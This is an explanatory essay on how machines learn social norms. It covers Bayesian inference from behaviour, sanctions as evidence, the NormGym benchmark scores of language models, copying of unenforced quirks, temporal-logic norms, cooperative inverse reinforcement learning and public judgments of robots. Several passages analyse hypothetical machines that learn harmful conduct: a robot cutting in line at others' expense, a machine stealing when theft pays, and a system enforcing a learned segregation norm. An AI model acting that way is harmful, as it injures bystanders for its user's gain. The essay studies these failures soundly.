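The game takes place in an orchard beside a river. Eating an apple gives an agent a reward of 1, and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so everyone benefits when someone cleans it. Each agent has its own marked territory and one of three roles (cleaner, farmer or egalitarian), which the others can recognize from its appearance.

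A prohibition rules out actions that have a certain effect, such as stepping onto an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds more than 30% of the river polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner considers 68 candidate rules and gives each a starting probability of 0.05. After every action it observes, it updates each rule separately:

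P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

To calculate P(action | rule), the learner works out how an agent would plan if that rule were the only one, then applies the softmax. It doesn't have to infer what the other agents want, because an apple is worth 1 to all of them.

In a simplified case, an agent standing next to a neighbour's apple can take it or walk past, and nothing later depends on the choice. With no rule, taking the apple is worth 1 more than walking past, so the agent walks past 27% of the time. Oldenburg and Tan subtract 1 for a violation, which cancels out the apple's value, so under the rule the agent walks past 50% of the time. Each time an agent walks past, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. The learner starts to obey a rule when its probability reaches 0.95, which takes ten such observations. If an agent then takes an apple,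 the probability falls only slightly, to just under 0.95.

### Real norms and false ones

In the main test, three experienced agents, one in each role, followed five norms while an egalitarian newcomer learned from their actions. After 300 steps, the newcomer had accepted an average of 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. That works out to roughly 13 accepted rules, 9 of them false. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted about three rules, one or two of them false, so as it observed more, it added false rules faster than real ones.

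Some of the false rules were almost harmless. The list includes obligations to clean the river at 30% pollution, at 35%, and so on up to 60%. A cleaner who always acts at 30% also satisfies the obligations at higher levels. Because the learner updates each rule separately, evidence that supports the real rule also supports the redundant ones.

Other false rules could do more damage. The learner sometimes inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the other agents cleaned the river regularly and so avoided that state. A machine that followed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning. The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4.

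The system can learn a rule that depends on role only if the designer includes it in the list of candidates. Of the 68 candidates, 36 are obligations that each apply to one role, such as cleaners, 31 are prohibitions, and one is an obligation to sanction violators. None of the prohibitions mentions a role, although some depend on whose territory an apple is in. The learner could therefore learn that only cleaners have to clean, but it couldn't learn a prohibition that applies to students and not teachers. A designer could easily add such prohibitions, because the rule language has a term for an agent's appearance.

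Norms for a single role are also harder to learn because fewer agents demonstrate them. In another experiment, six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans, and newcomers who didn't know the norms replaced any that died. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations didn't reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, and agents sometimes abandoned a job halfway because they chose again every ten steps which norms to follow.

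The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms, which can lead to norms that nobody wants. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents, the learners often converged on pointless rules, such as not moving while facing east, even though no agent had demanded this of another.

None of these experiments included sanctions, so the learner's only evidence was what agents did. The learner can separate a norm from a known desire for apples, which partly addresses the first limit. But if an agent left a neighbour's apple alone out of kindness, the learner would count this as evidence of a norm.

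### What a shout can add

Oldenburg and Tan point out that a sanction both gives people a reason to comply and provides evidence that a norm exists. Mud and a rule against crossing explain an empty lawn equally well, however many walkers the observer films. Suppose one walker then crosses and a bystander shouts at them. If perhaps 30% of crossings lead to a shout when a norm forbids crossing, and perhaps 1% do when the lawn is merely muddy, that one shout favours the norm by 30 to 1.

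Silence is weaker evidence than a shout. A silent crossing favours mud by only 0.99/0.70, or 1.4 to 1, so it takes about ten to cancel out one shout. In the film of the ice-cream stand, five people cut in and nobody objected. With the same percentages, this is evidence of 5.7 to 1 against an enforced norm, even though 95% of customers waited.

An observer may have to wait a long time to see a sanction. If 5% of customers cut in line and 30% of those get a complaint, the observer will see one complaint for every 67 customers on average. If only 1 customer in 1,000 cuts in, the observer will see one for every 3,300. The norms that people follow most faithfully therefore produce the fewest sanctions. Praise for following a norm would also be evidence of it, but people rarely thank a stranger for waiting in line.

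Who objects also matters. When someone cuts in, the family at the front loses a minute, so they may complain only out of annoyance. A passer-by loses nothing, so their objection is better evidence of a norm. Considering who objects helps with the first limit, because it separates what people demand of each other from what benefits them personally.

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define a sanction as information from other people that makes someone more likely to do one thing than another when the reverse was true before. For example, a customer who was about to cut into a queue might wait after hearing someone else get told off for it. They emphasize that sanctions affect everyone who sees or hears about them, including through gossip. They also treat the signs of approval and disapproval as conventions that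 people have to learn, so a machine that doesn't recognize a raised eyebrow as disapproval will miss the sanction.

Sanctions can help with the second limit too. In the classroom film, the teacher talked 95 times without raising a hand. If the norm applied to teachers and 30% of violations led to an objection, the chance of seeing no objections would be about 1 in 500 trillion, so the observer could confidently conclude that teachers are exempt. But students may be afraid to correct a teacher. If they would object to only 1% of violations, the lack of objections favours an exemption by only 2.6 to 1. When people don't dare to criticize someone in a role, it is therefore hard to tell whether the role is exempt from the norm or its power prevents objections.

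### Learning from red Xs

NormGym, a test by Li and colleagues, has 50 hidden norms in four families. Every violation gets an immediate red X, whereas real sanctions are often subtle or delayed.

| Family | Number of norms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Keep out of a marked zone; leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns; walk clockwise |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag; queue along the wall |
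| Allocation | 11 | At most one person in a zone; a different door for each group |

Seven of the 11 allocation norms depend on social group. Three assign each shirt colour its own door, three assign each colour its own seating area, and one lets people share a zone only with members of their own group. In the tests, the newcomer plays a member of each group in turn, so it needs the rules for each of the three groups. The model is given a text description of which group everyone belongs to, so it doesn't have to work this out.

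The next table shows how often each system completed its task without a violation, in the same café where it had learned the norm.

| System | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
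| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four smaller models did far worse. Ministral-3-8B scored 3.3% overall, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.3%, and Llama-3.2-11B and GLM-4.6V-Flash both scored 0%. An ordinary reinforcement learner, trained separately on each norm for a million steps, reached 12.7% at best. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and show the best result rather than the average, because Li and colleagues mainly wanted to check that people could solve the tasks.

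The tasks themselves were easy for the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, which reached 95.7% of its goals when violations are ignored. Its overall score in unfamiliar places was 51.3%, nearly as high as in familiar ones, so it could usually transfer what it had learned.

The models' stated beliefs about the norm improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting Xs. Many of their rules were false. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. It once correctly described a queue that bends to the left but added an exit route and no-go areas that didn't exist.

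Li and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms better. It did best when trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge others' actions. Its success rate on norms it hadn't trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other people.

Learning from sanctions is easier in NormGym than in most real communities. At least one character always breaks the norm during the learning phase, so the learner gets to see a sanction. Every violation gets an X, so if a character breaks a supposed norm even once without getting an X, the learner can be sure that the norm doesn't exist. At the ice-cream stand, even five cut-ins without a complaint were only weak evidence.

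### Copying what nobody enforces

Many sanctions don't reveal what someone did wrong. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small language model that joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The two established models followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the other two replied only "No response." The newcomer benefited from learning the norm because the other models' reasoning helped it answer correctly.

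Keeping a record of past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the norms, even with a strong model. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a separate component that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. Some versions first wrote down a guess at the norm, and one compared accepted messages with rejected ones. These versions did much better, although results varied widely between norms and models.

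The researchers then gave the established models personal quirks that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the quirks were a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component wrote a rule that required all four. In general, the better a system followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. The versions designed to take sanctions into account copied fewer quirks but still copied some.

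Wynn and colleagues also tried making the quirks a hindrance by limiting messages to 200 words and adding quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomer still copied them, and as a result it followed the norm less often and got more questions wrong. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in this role, norm-following and accuracy both fell by more than half. Children also copy unnecessary actions, but they do it less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

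Like taking milk in coffee, and unlike standing in line, the quirks had some prevalence but no normative demand. The newcomer could have tested for demand by sending four messages, each leaving out a different one of the four markers, and only one message would have gone unanswered.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters the same irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because NormGym marks the exact move that broke the norm, and Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already mastered.

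### Instructions

An instruction can include the reason that a silent refusal leaves out, as "Don't, that's Casey's!" does. Many instructions contain less. In the ownership study by Tan and colleagues, the robot uses Bayes' rule to work out what an instruction such as "don't throw that away" implies:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that a mug has an owner and, independently, a 25% probability that some other rule protects it. The instruction raises the probability of an owner to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5, so the robot still can't be sure that anyone owns the mug.

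People also leave out conditions when they state a rule. Tan and colleagues point out that "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". The robot therefore narrows a stated rule that would forbid something people have already allowed. It doesn't widen the rule to cover everyone's belongings, because a speaker who meant that would normally have said so.

Instructions can teach a norm that everyone follows, because they don't depend on violations. They can also specify who a norm applies to, but a robot can only store that information if its rule language has a suitable term, such as Tan and colleagues' "owned by". A robot without a term for "guest" couldn't record a rule about guests even if someone stated it clearly.

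### Norms in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. It has symbols for "always" (G), "next" (X), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). This makes it possible to write norms that a reward based only on the current state can't capture, such as the rule for the footbridge:

G(left bank → X X right bank)

Whenever someone is on the left bank, they must be on the right bank two steps later.

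*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) applies this language to conflicts between norms. Its program scores how badly someone broke a norm by counting the fewest time steps that would have to be deleted from a recording of their behaviour for the norm to hold. A walker who must always keep off the lawn and spends three time steps on it scores 3, before any discounting. The program multiplies each score by the norm's weight, adds up the results and looks for the behaviour with the lowest total. If a library has a norm of silence with weight 1 and a norm of warning people about danger with weight 5, the program will choose a few seconds of shouting over a longer failure to warn. This measure treats long violations as worse than short ones, which Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge is probably wrong for real moral norms.

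They also learn the weights from demonstrations, by looking for weights that make the softmax reproduce the observed behaviour. They tested this in a grid of nine squares, where an agent should spend as much time as possible in a good square and avoid a bad one on the direct route. The agent's behaviour depended on the ratio of the second norm's weight to the first's.

| Ratio of weights | What the agent does | True ratio | Learned ratio |
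|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad square | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Makes a short detour | 3 | 2.1 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Makes a long detour | 11.5 | 11 |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good square | 15.7 | No weight on the good square |

Every learned ratio falls in the correct range, but some are far from the true value. All ratios within a range lead to the same route, so more recordings of this grid couldn't narrow them down. A grid with a different layout could. In the last case, the program also gave some weight to avoiding the good square, a norm the agent didn't have.

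The designer has to supply the list of norms. The calculation gets much slower as the list grows, because at each step the program checks every combination of norms it could suspend. Ten norms have 1,024 combinations, and 80 have about 10²⁴.

Explicit norms also let a machine explain its actions. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shopping robot that can say it had to pay before leaving the store. They argue that a reward function can't represent a conflict between norms, only the resulting choice. That seems too strong for a reward with a separate, labelled feature for each norm, because a reader could see which feature outweighed which. The argument does apply to rewards that combine everything into one number.

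Writing norms in logic doesn't by itself distinguish norms from goals. In the grid, spending time in the good square is a goal, but the program treats it as a norm. Rules can differ across people by including a condition such as "if you are the teacher", but the designer has to provide that label.

Scheutz and Little's own method learns simple rules directly from observation, without a list of norms. If all the demonstrators do the same thing in a given state, the method treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats all those actions as permitted. It treats anything nobody does as forbidden. In a simulated supermarket, the method was much faster than maximum-entropy IRL, which took about 50 hours to learn a reward for fetching a basket. From 1,000 recordings, the method identified an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 locations where the robot had to choose an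 action.

Most of these obligations were probably just the quickest way to the baskets. Scheutz and Little admit that the method can mistake the best action for an obligatory one, and all 1,000 recordings came from the same trained agent, so their agreement isn't surprising. The method also assumes that everyone follows the same norms. In the classroom, where students raise their hands and the teacher doesn't, it would infer that raising a hand and not raising one are both permitted for everyone.

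### Asking people first

Another approach starts by asking people what their norms are. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes hybrid systems as a way to combine the transparency of written rules with the flexibility of learning. In a 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues proposed such a system for robots and reported two experiments on collecting norms.

In the first study, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one isn't allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place. Prohibitions were more often shared between places, with only 37 of 80 appearing for a single place.

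These lists show which norms come to mind first, but other norms may also apply. In the second experiment, 100 people saw a picture of a place and a series of actions, and decided whether each action was prescribed or prohibited there. More than 90% recognized the prescriptions that others had listed for that place, but about half also accepted prescriptions listed for other places. Norms may therefore be less specific to one place than the figure of 70 out of 80 suggests.

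The proposed robot begins with a set of norms collected in this way. Each norm gives an action in a context a strength of demand between −1 and 1. People from the community where the robot will work then play a game with it, first in text and later in virtual reality. The robot gets a task, such as delivering medicine to a patient, and proposes a plan. The players can tell it that it has misjudged the context, missed a norm, or given a norm too much or too little importance. A robot that knows to be quiet in a patient's room might learn from the players that it should still answer the patient's questions.

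The game gives the robot a safe way to learn prohibitions. In a community that follows its norms, people rarely see what happens when someone breaks a prohibition, but in the game the robot can propose a forbidden action and be corrected. The players still have to notice the mistake and point it out, and Malle and colleagues expect people to teach prescriptions more readily than prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues also penalize the robot for breaking norms but don't reward it for following them. Otherwise it could collect unlimited rewards for things it wasn't doing, such as crashing into each object in the room. They treat efficiency as a mild norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can weigh speed against politeness on the same scale.

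This proposal addresses both limits more directly than the others. It asks people what one is supposed to do, which is a question about demands, so the answers are less likely to confuse norms with personal desires. The researchers also define a context as a place together with a role, so they can ask about waiters and customers separately. But they have to know which roles to ask about, and the robot has to recognize those roles when it starts work. People's answers may also differ from what they enforce. The chapter describes a design that had not yet been fully tested.

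## From what people do to what the machine should do

Even if a machine had learned exactly what everyone in a community wants and what they demand of one another, its designers would still have to decide whose wants it should serve, which norms apply to a machine, and whether the community's usual conduct is right.

### Whose reward the machine pursues

IRL infers the reward function of the person being observed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a machine should not maximize that function as its own, although this is the simplest way to use it. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. In the café, a robot that adopted a customer's reward function would join the line to get a cup for itself.

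"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. The human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. If the human wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee.

Since both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, an office worker and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items first, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

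Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot running ordinary IRL would infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

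Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who ignored the robot's learning went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one who was teaching also visited other good areas. The robot did better after the teaching demonstrations, even though it interpreted them with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes the demonstrator isn't teaching.

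Lessons can also mislead a program that treats them as ordinary behaviour. Someone showing a robot how to queue might wait even behind people who aren't ready to order, just to make the rule clear. The robot's program would then overestimate how much people value waiting.

### When people want different things

In this game, the robot gives other people's interests only as much weight as the person it serves does. Suppose Ana sends a robot to the ice-cream stand, where a family of four is ahead of it and a minute is worth 1 to everybody. Her altruism weight, λ, is 0.1, and she doesn't care about the norm. Cutting in saves her a minute but delays each of the four by a minute, which lowers her reward by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A robot that has learned her reward perfectly and works as designed will therefore cut in, leaving Ana better off by 0.6 and the family worse off by 4.

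Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives, but only as an interesting extension. One option is to add up everyone's rewards. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual argument for this, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the people and the machine all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then it must maximize a weighted sum:

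k₁ × (utility of person 1) + k₂ × (utility of person 2) + …

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, which make sense only if everyone's utility is on the same scale, and IRL doesn't provide a common scale. If Ana and Bo each wait in line 95% of the time, they look the same to the observer. But if Bo chooses less reliably, with a β of 0.5 compared with Ana's 1, waiting is worth twice as much to him. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both would underestimate Bo's interests by half.

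Sharing a robot also weakens the incentive to teach honestly. Suppose Ana and Bo share a robot that has one free hour and uses it to clean whichever of their rooms adds more to their combined value. Ana values a clean room at 3, and Bo values one at 4. If Ana behaves as though she values hers at 5, the robot will clean her room instead of Bo's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that planning for all of humanity would be computationally intractable, and that no developer who could build an impartial machine would have an incentive to do so. They prefer many systems that serve different people and purposes within agreed limits. If those limits required errand robots to wait in line, Ana's robot would wait whatever the value of her λ.

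### Norms for robots

A classroom robot is neither a student nor a teacher, so demonstrations by students and teachers don't show which norms apply to it. In the reward function with a feature for being the teacher, that feature would be 0 for the robot, as it is for a student. The robot would therefore wait for permission to speak, even if the school had bought it to answer questions.

Researchers have studied whether people apply the same norms to robots as to humans, mostly with dilemmas about life and death. In one, a runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when Malle, Scheutz and colleagues used this dilemma in 2015, people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice the one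 miner. They blamed humans considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost equally for either.

The difference in norms has not held up well. The same review describes a study by Komatsu that found no difference in what people considered wrong for humans and for robots. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Malle's group that reported thirteen studies and concluded that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas.

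The difference in blame has lasted longer. The thirteen studies found that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing, and *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan. A robot that learned only from how people criticize each other might therefore underestimate how strongly they would object if it did nothing.

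Chen and Xie gave the mine-train dilemma to 1,002 adults in the United States. Each participant read one of four versions.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to do so | 62.9% | 65.3% |

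People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the gap in the last column could easily be chance. Merely mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's action by about 10 percentage points. Some other comparisons are less certain. For example, the engineers' 65.3% is clearly below the robot's 78.7% but not clearly below the repairman's 73.1%.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a single tragic choice into a standing policy, which people may find harder to accept. Or people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Some participants raised this objection in their written answers, more often when they were told in the question that engineers had programmed the robot (12.4%) than when they weren't (7.6%).

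A designer who surveys people about a robot's norms therefore has to choose the question carefully. "May the robot interrupt the teacher?" and "May we program the robot to interrupt the teacher?" could get different answers. The answers may also be hard to record. In Chen and Xie's experiment, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible but that it should happen anyway. Malle and colleagues' scale of demand, which runs from prohibited to prescribed, has no point that represents that answer.

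Across eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. So people also do not simply expect robots to save as many lives as possible. Designers cannot tell from any of these dilemmas whether a robot should raise its hand or queue behind people, so they would have to ask about those norms separately.

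### Standards that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that designers align each system with standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. In their account, such an assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It gives a person's deeper values priority over a passing request, and it may refuse to harm others.

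They argue that developers already do something like this when they train language models on human ratings. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally want it. Their ratings are evidence of how well the answer meets a standard, although developers often call them preferences.

For the classroom robot, teachers, students and parents would have to agree on what the robot is for before it had any norms to learn. Demonstrations could help later, once robots had worked in classrooms under such an agreement. Recordings of those robots, and of people correcting them, would show a new robot what the role involves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify who should decide on these standards but deliberately leave their content open.

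### Learning from shoplifters

Even a machine with a well-defined role may learn from people who behave badly. In Arnold and colleagues' simulated shop, where a thief gets a trinket worth 60 but loses 100 if caught, stealing beats buying whenever the chance of getting caught is below 0.3. If the chance is 0.1, stealing is worth 50 and buying is worth 30. A learner that watches shoppers with these rewards will correctly infer that they want the trinket and dislike paying and getting caught, but a machine that acts on the same rewards will steal. If the shop installs cameras that raise the chance to 0.5, stealing is worth only 10 and the machine will pay, but only while the cameras work.

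Now suppose a different group of shoppers pays even though p is 0.1. If they choose well, they must have a reason not to steal that is worth at least 20 to them. A machine that learns this reward will pay too. IRL works equally well with both groups, and it doesn't indicate which one the machine should learn from. A designer who selects the honest shoppers has already decided that stealing is wrong.

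Arnold and colleagues object in particular that IRL is opaque, which makes the result hard to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to the machine. An explicit rule against leaving with unpaid goods, as in the hybrid approach they favour, would prevent the theft whatever the value of p, but somebody has to supply it.

Sanctions can help a machine learn a norm when people demand better conduct than they practise. If most shoppers steal but bystanders shout at thieves, a machine could learn that the community condemns theft. But a community can also demand things that are wrong. Some of the norms in NormGym assign each shirt colour its own seating area. In a real town that segregated its cafés by race, nearly everyone might comply, and people might strongly demand compliance and quickly sanction violations. A machine that learned this norm perfectly would help to enforce it. Zhi-Xuan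 and colleagues give a more ordinary case, in which most of the people who label data for an AI system don't notice certain kinds of discrimination. Giving every labeller's judgment equal weight would then train the system to do harm.

### From "is" to "ought"

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson objected in 2021 that learning values from behaviour derives an "ought" from an "is". A film of a shop may show that most shoppers steal, but it doesn't follow that a machine should steal. That conclusion needs another premise, such as "machines should do what most shoppers do", which no film could establish.

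The objection to inferring what a machine should do from what people do also applies when the shoppers are honest. The conclusion that the machine should pay is sensible, but the same reasoning would have it steal in a shop where people steal. Observing sanctions or asking people about their norms doesn't solve the problem, because what people demand is also a fact about them. A better learner would describe these facts more accurately, but that still wouldn't establish what the machine should do.

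One reply is that inferred values can be evidence about what a machine should do without being the final standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate a system's decision procedure from the standard that makes a decision right, and they treat people's stated preferences as information. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories, because copyright holders might have a right to veto this even though they are a minority.

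People at the ice-cream stand might agree that an errand robot may go ahead of others only if this leaves nobody worse off. The rule specifies what the robot ought to do, but the robot still has to find out who would be worse off. IRL can help it infer this from the customers' behaviour, which may show that Bo is in a hurry or that a group waiting for a friend doesn't mind. Using IRL this way doesn't require anyone to assume that the customers are behaving rightly.

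Much of the objection remains after this reply, because the standard still has to come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take it from agreement among the people affected. But the fact that people agreed doesn't by itself establish what machines should do, so this approach also needs the premise that machines should keep to terms everyone affected could accept. They defend that premise partly on practical grounds, because people with different values can all benefit from such terms, and partly by appeal to mutual respect, citing the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A shopkeeper could accept it, but would have good reason to reject the premise that machines should copy the shoppers.
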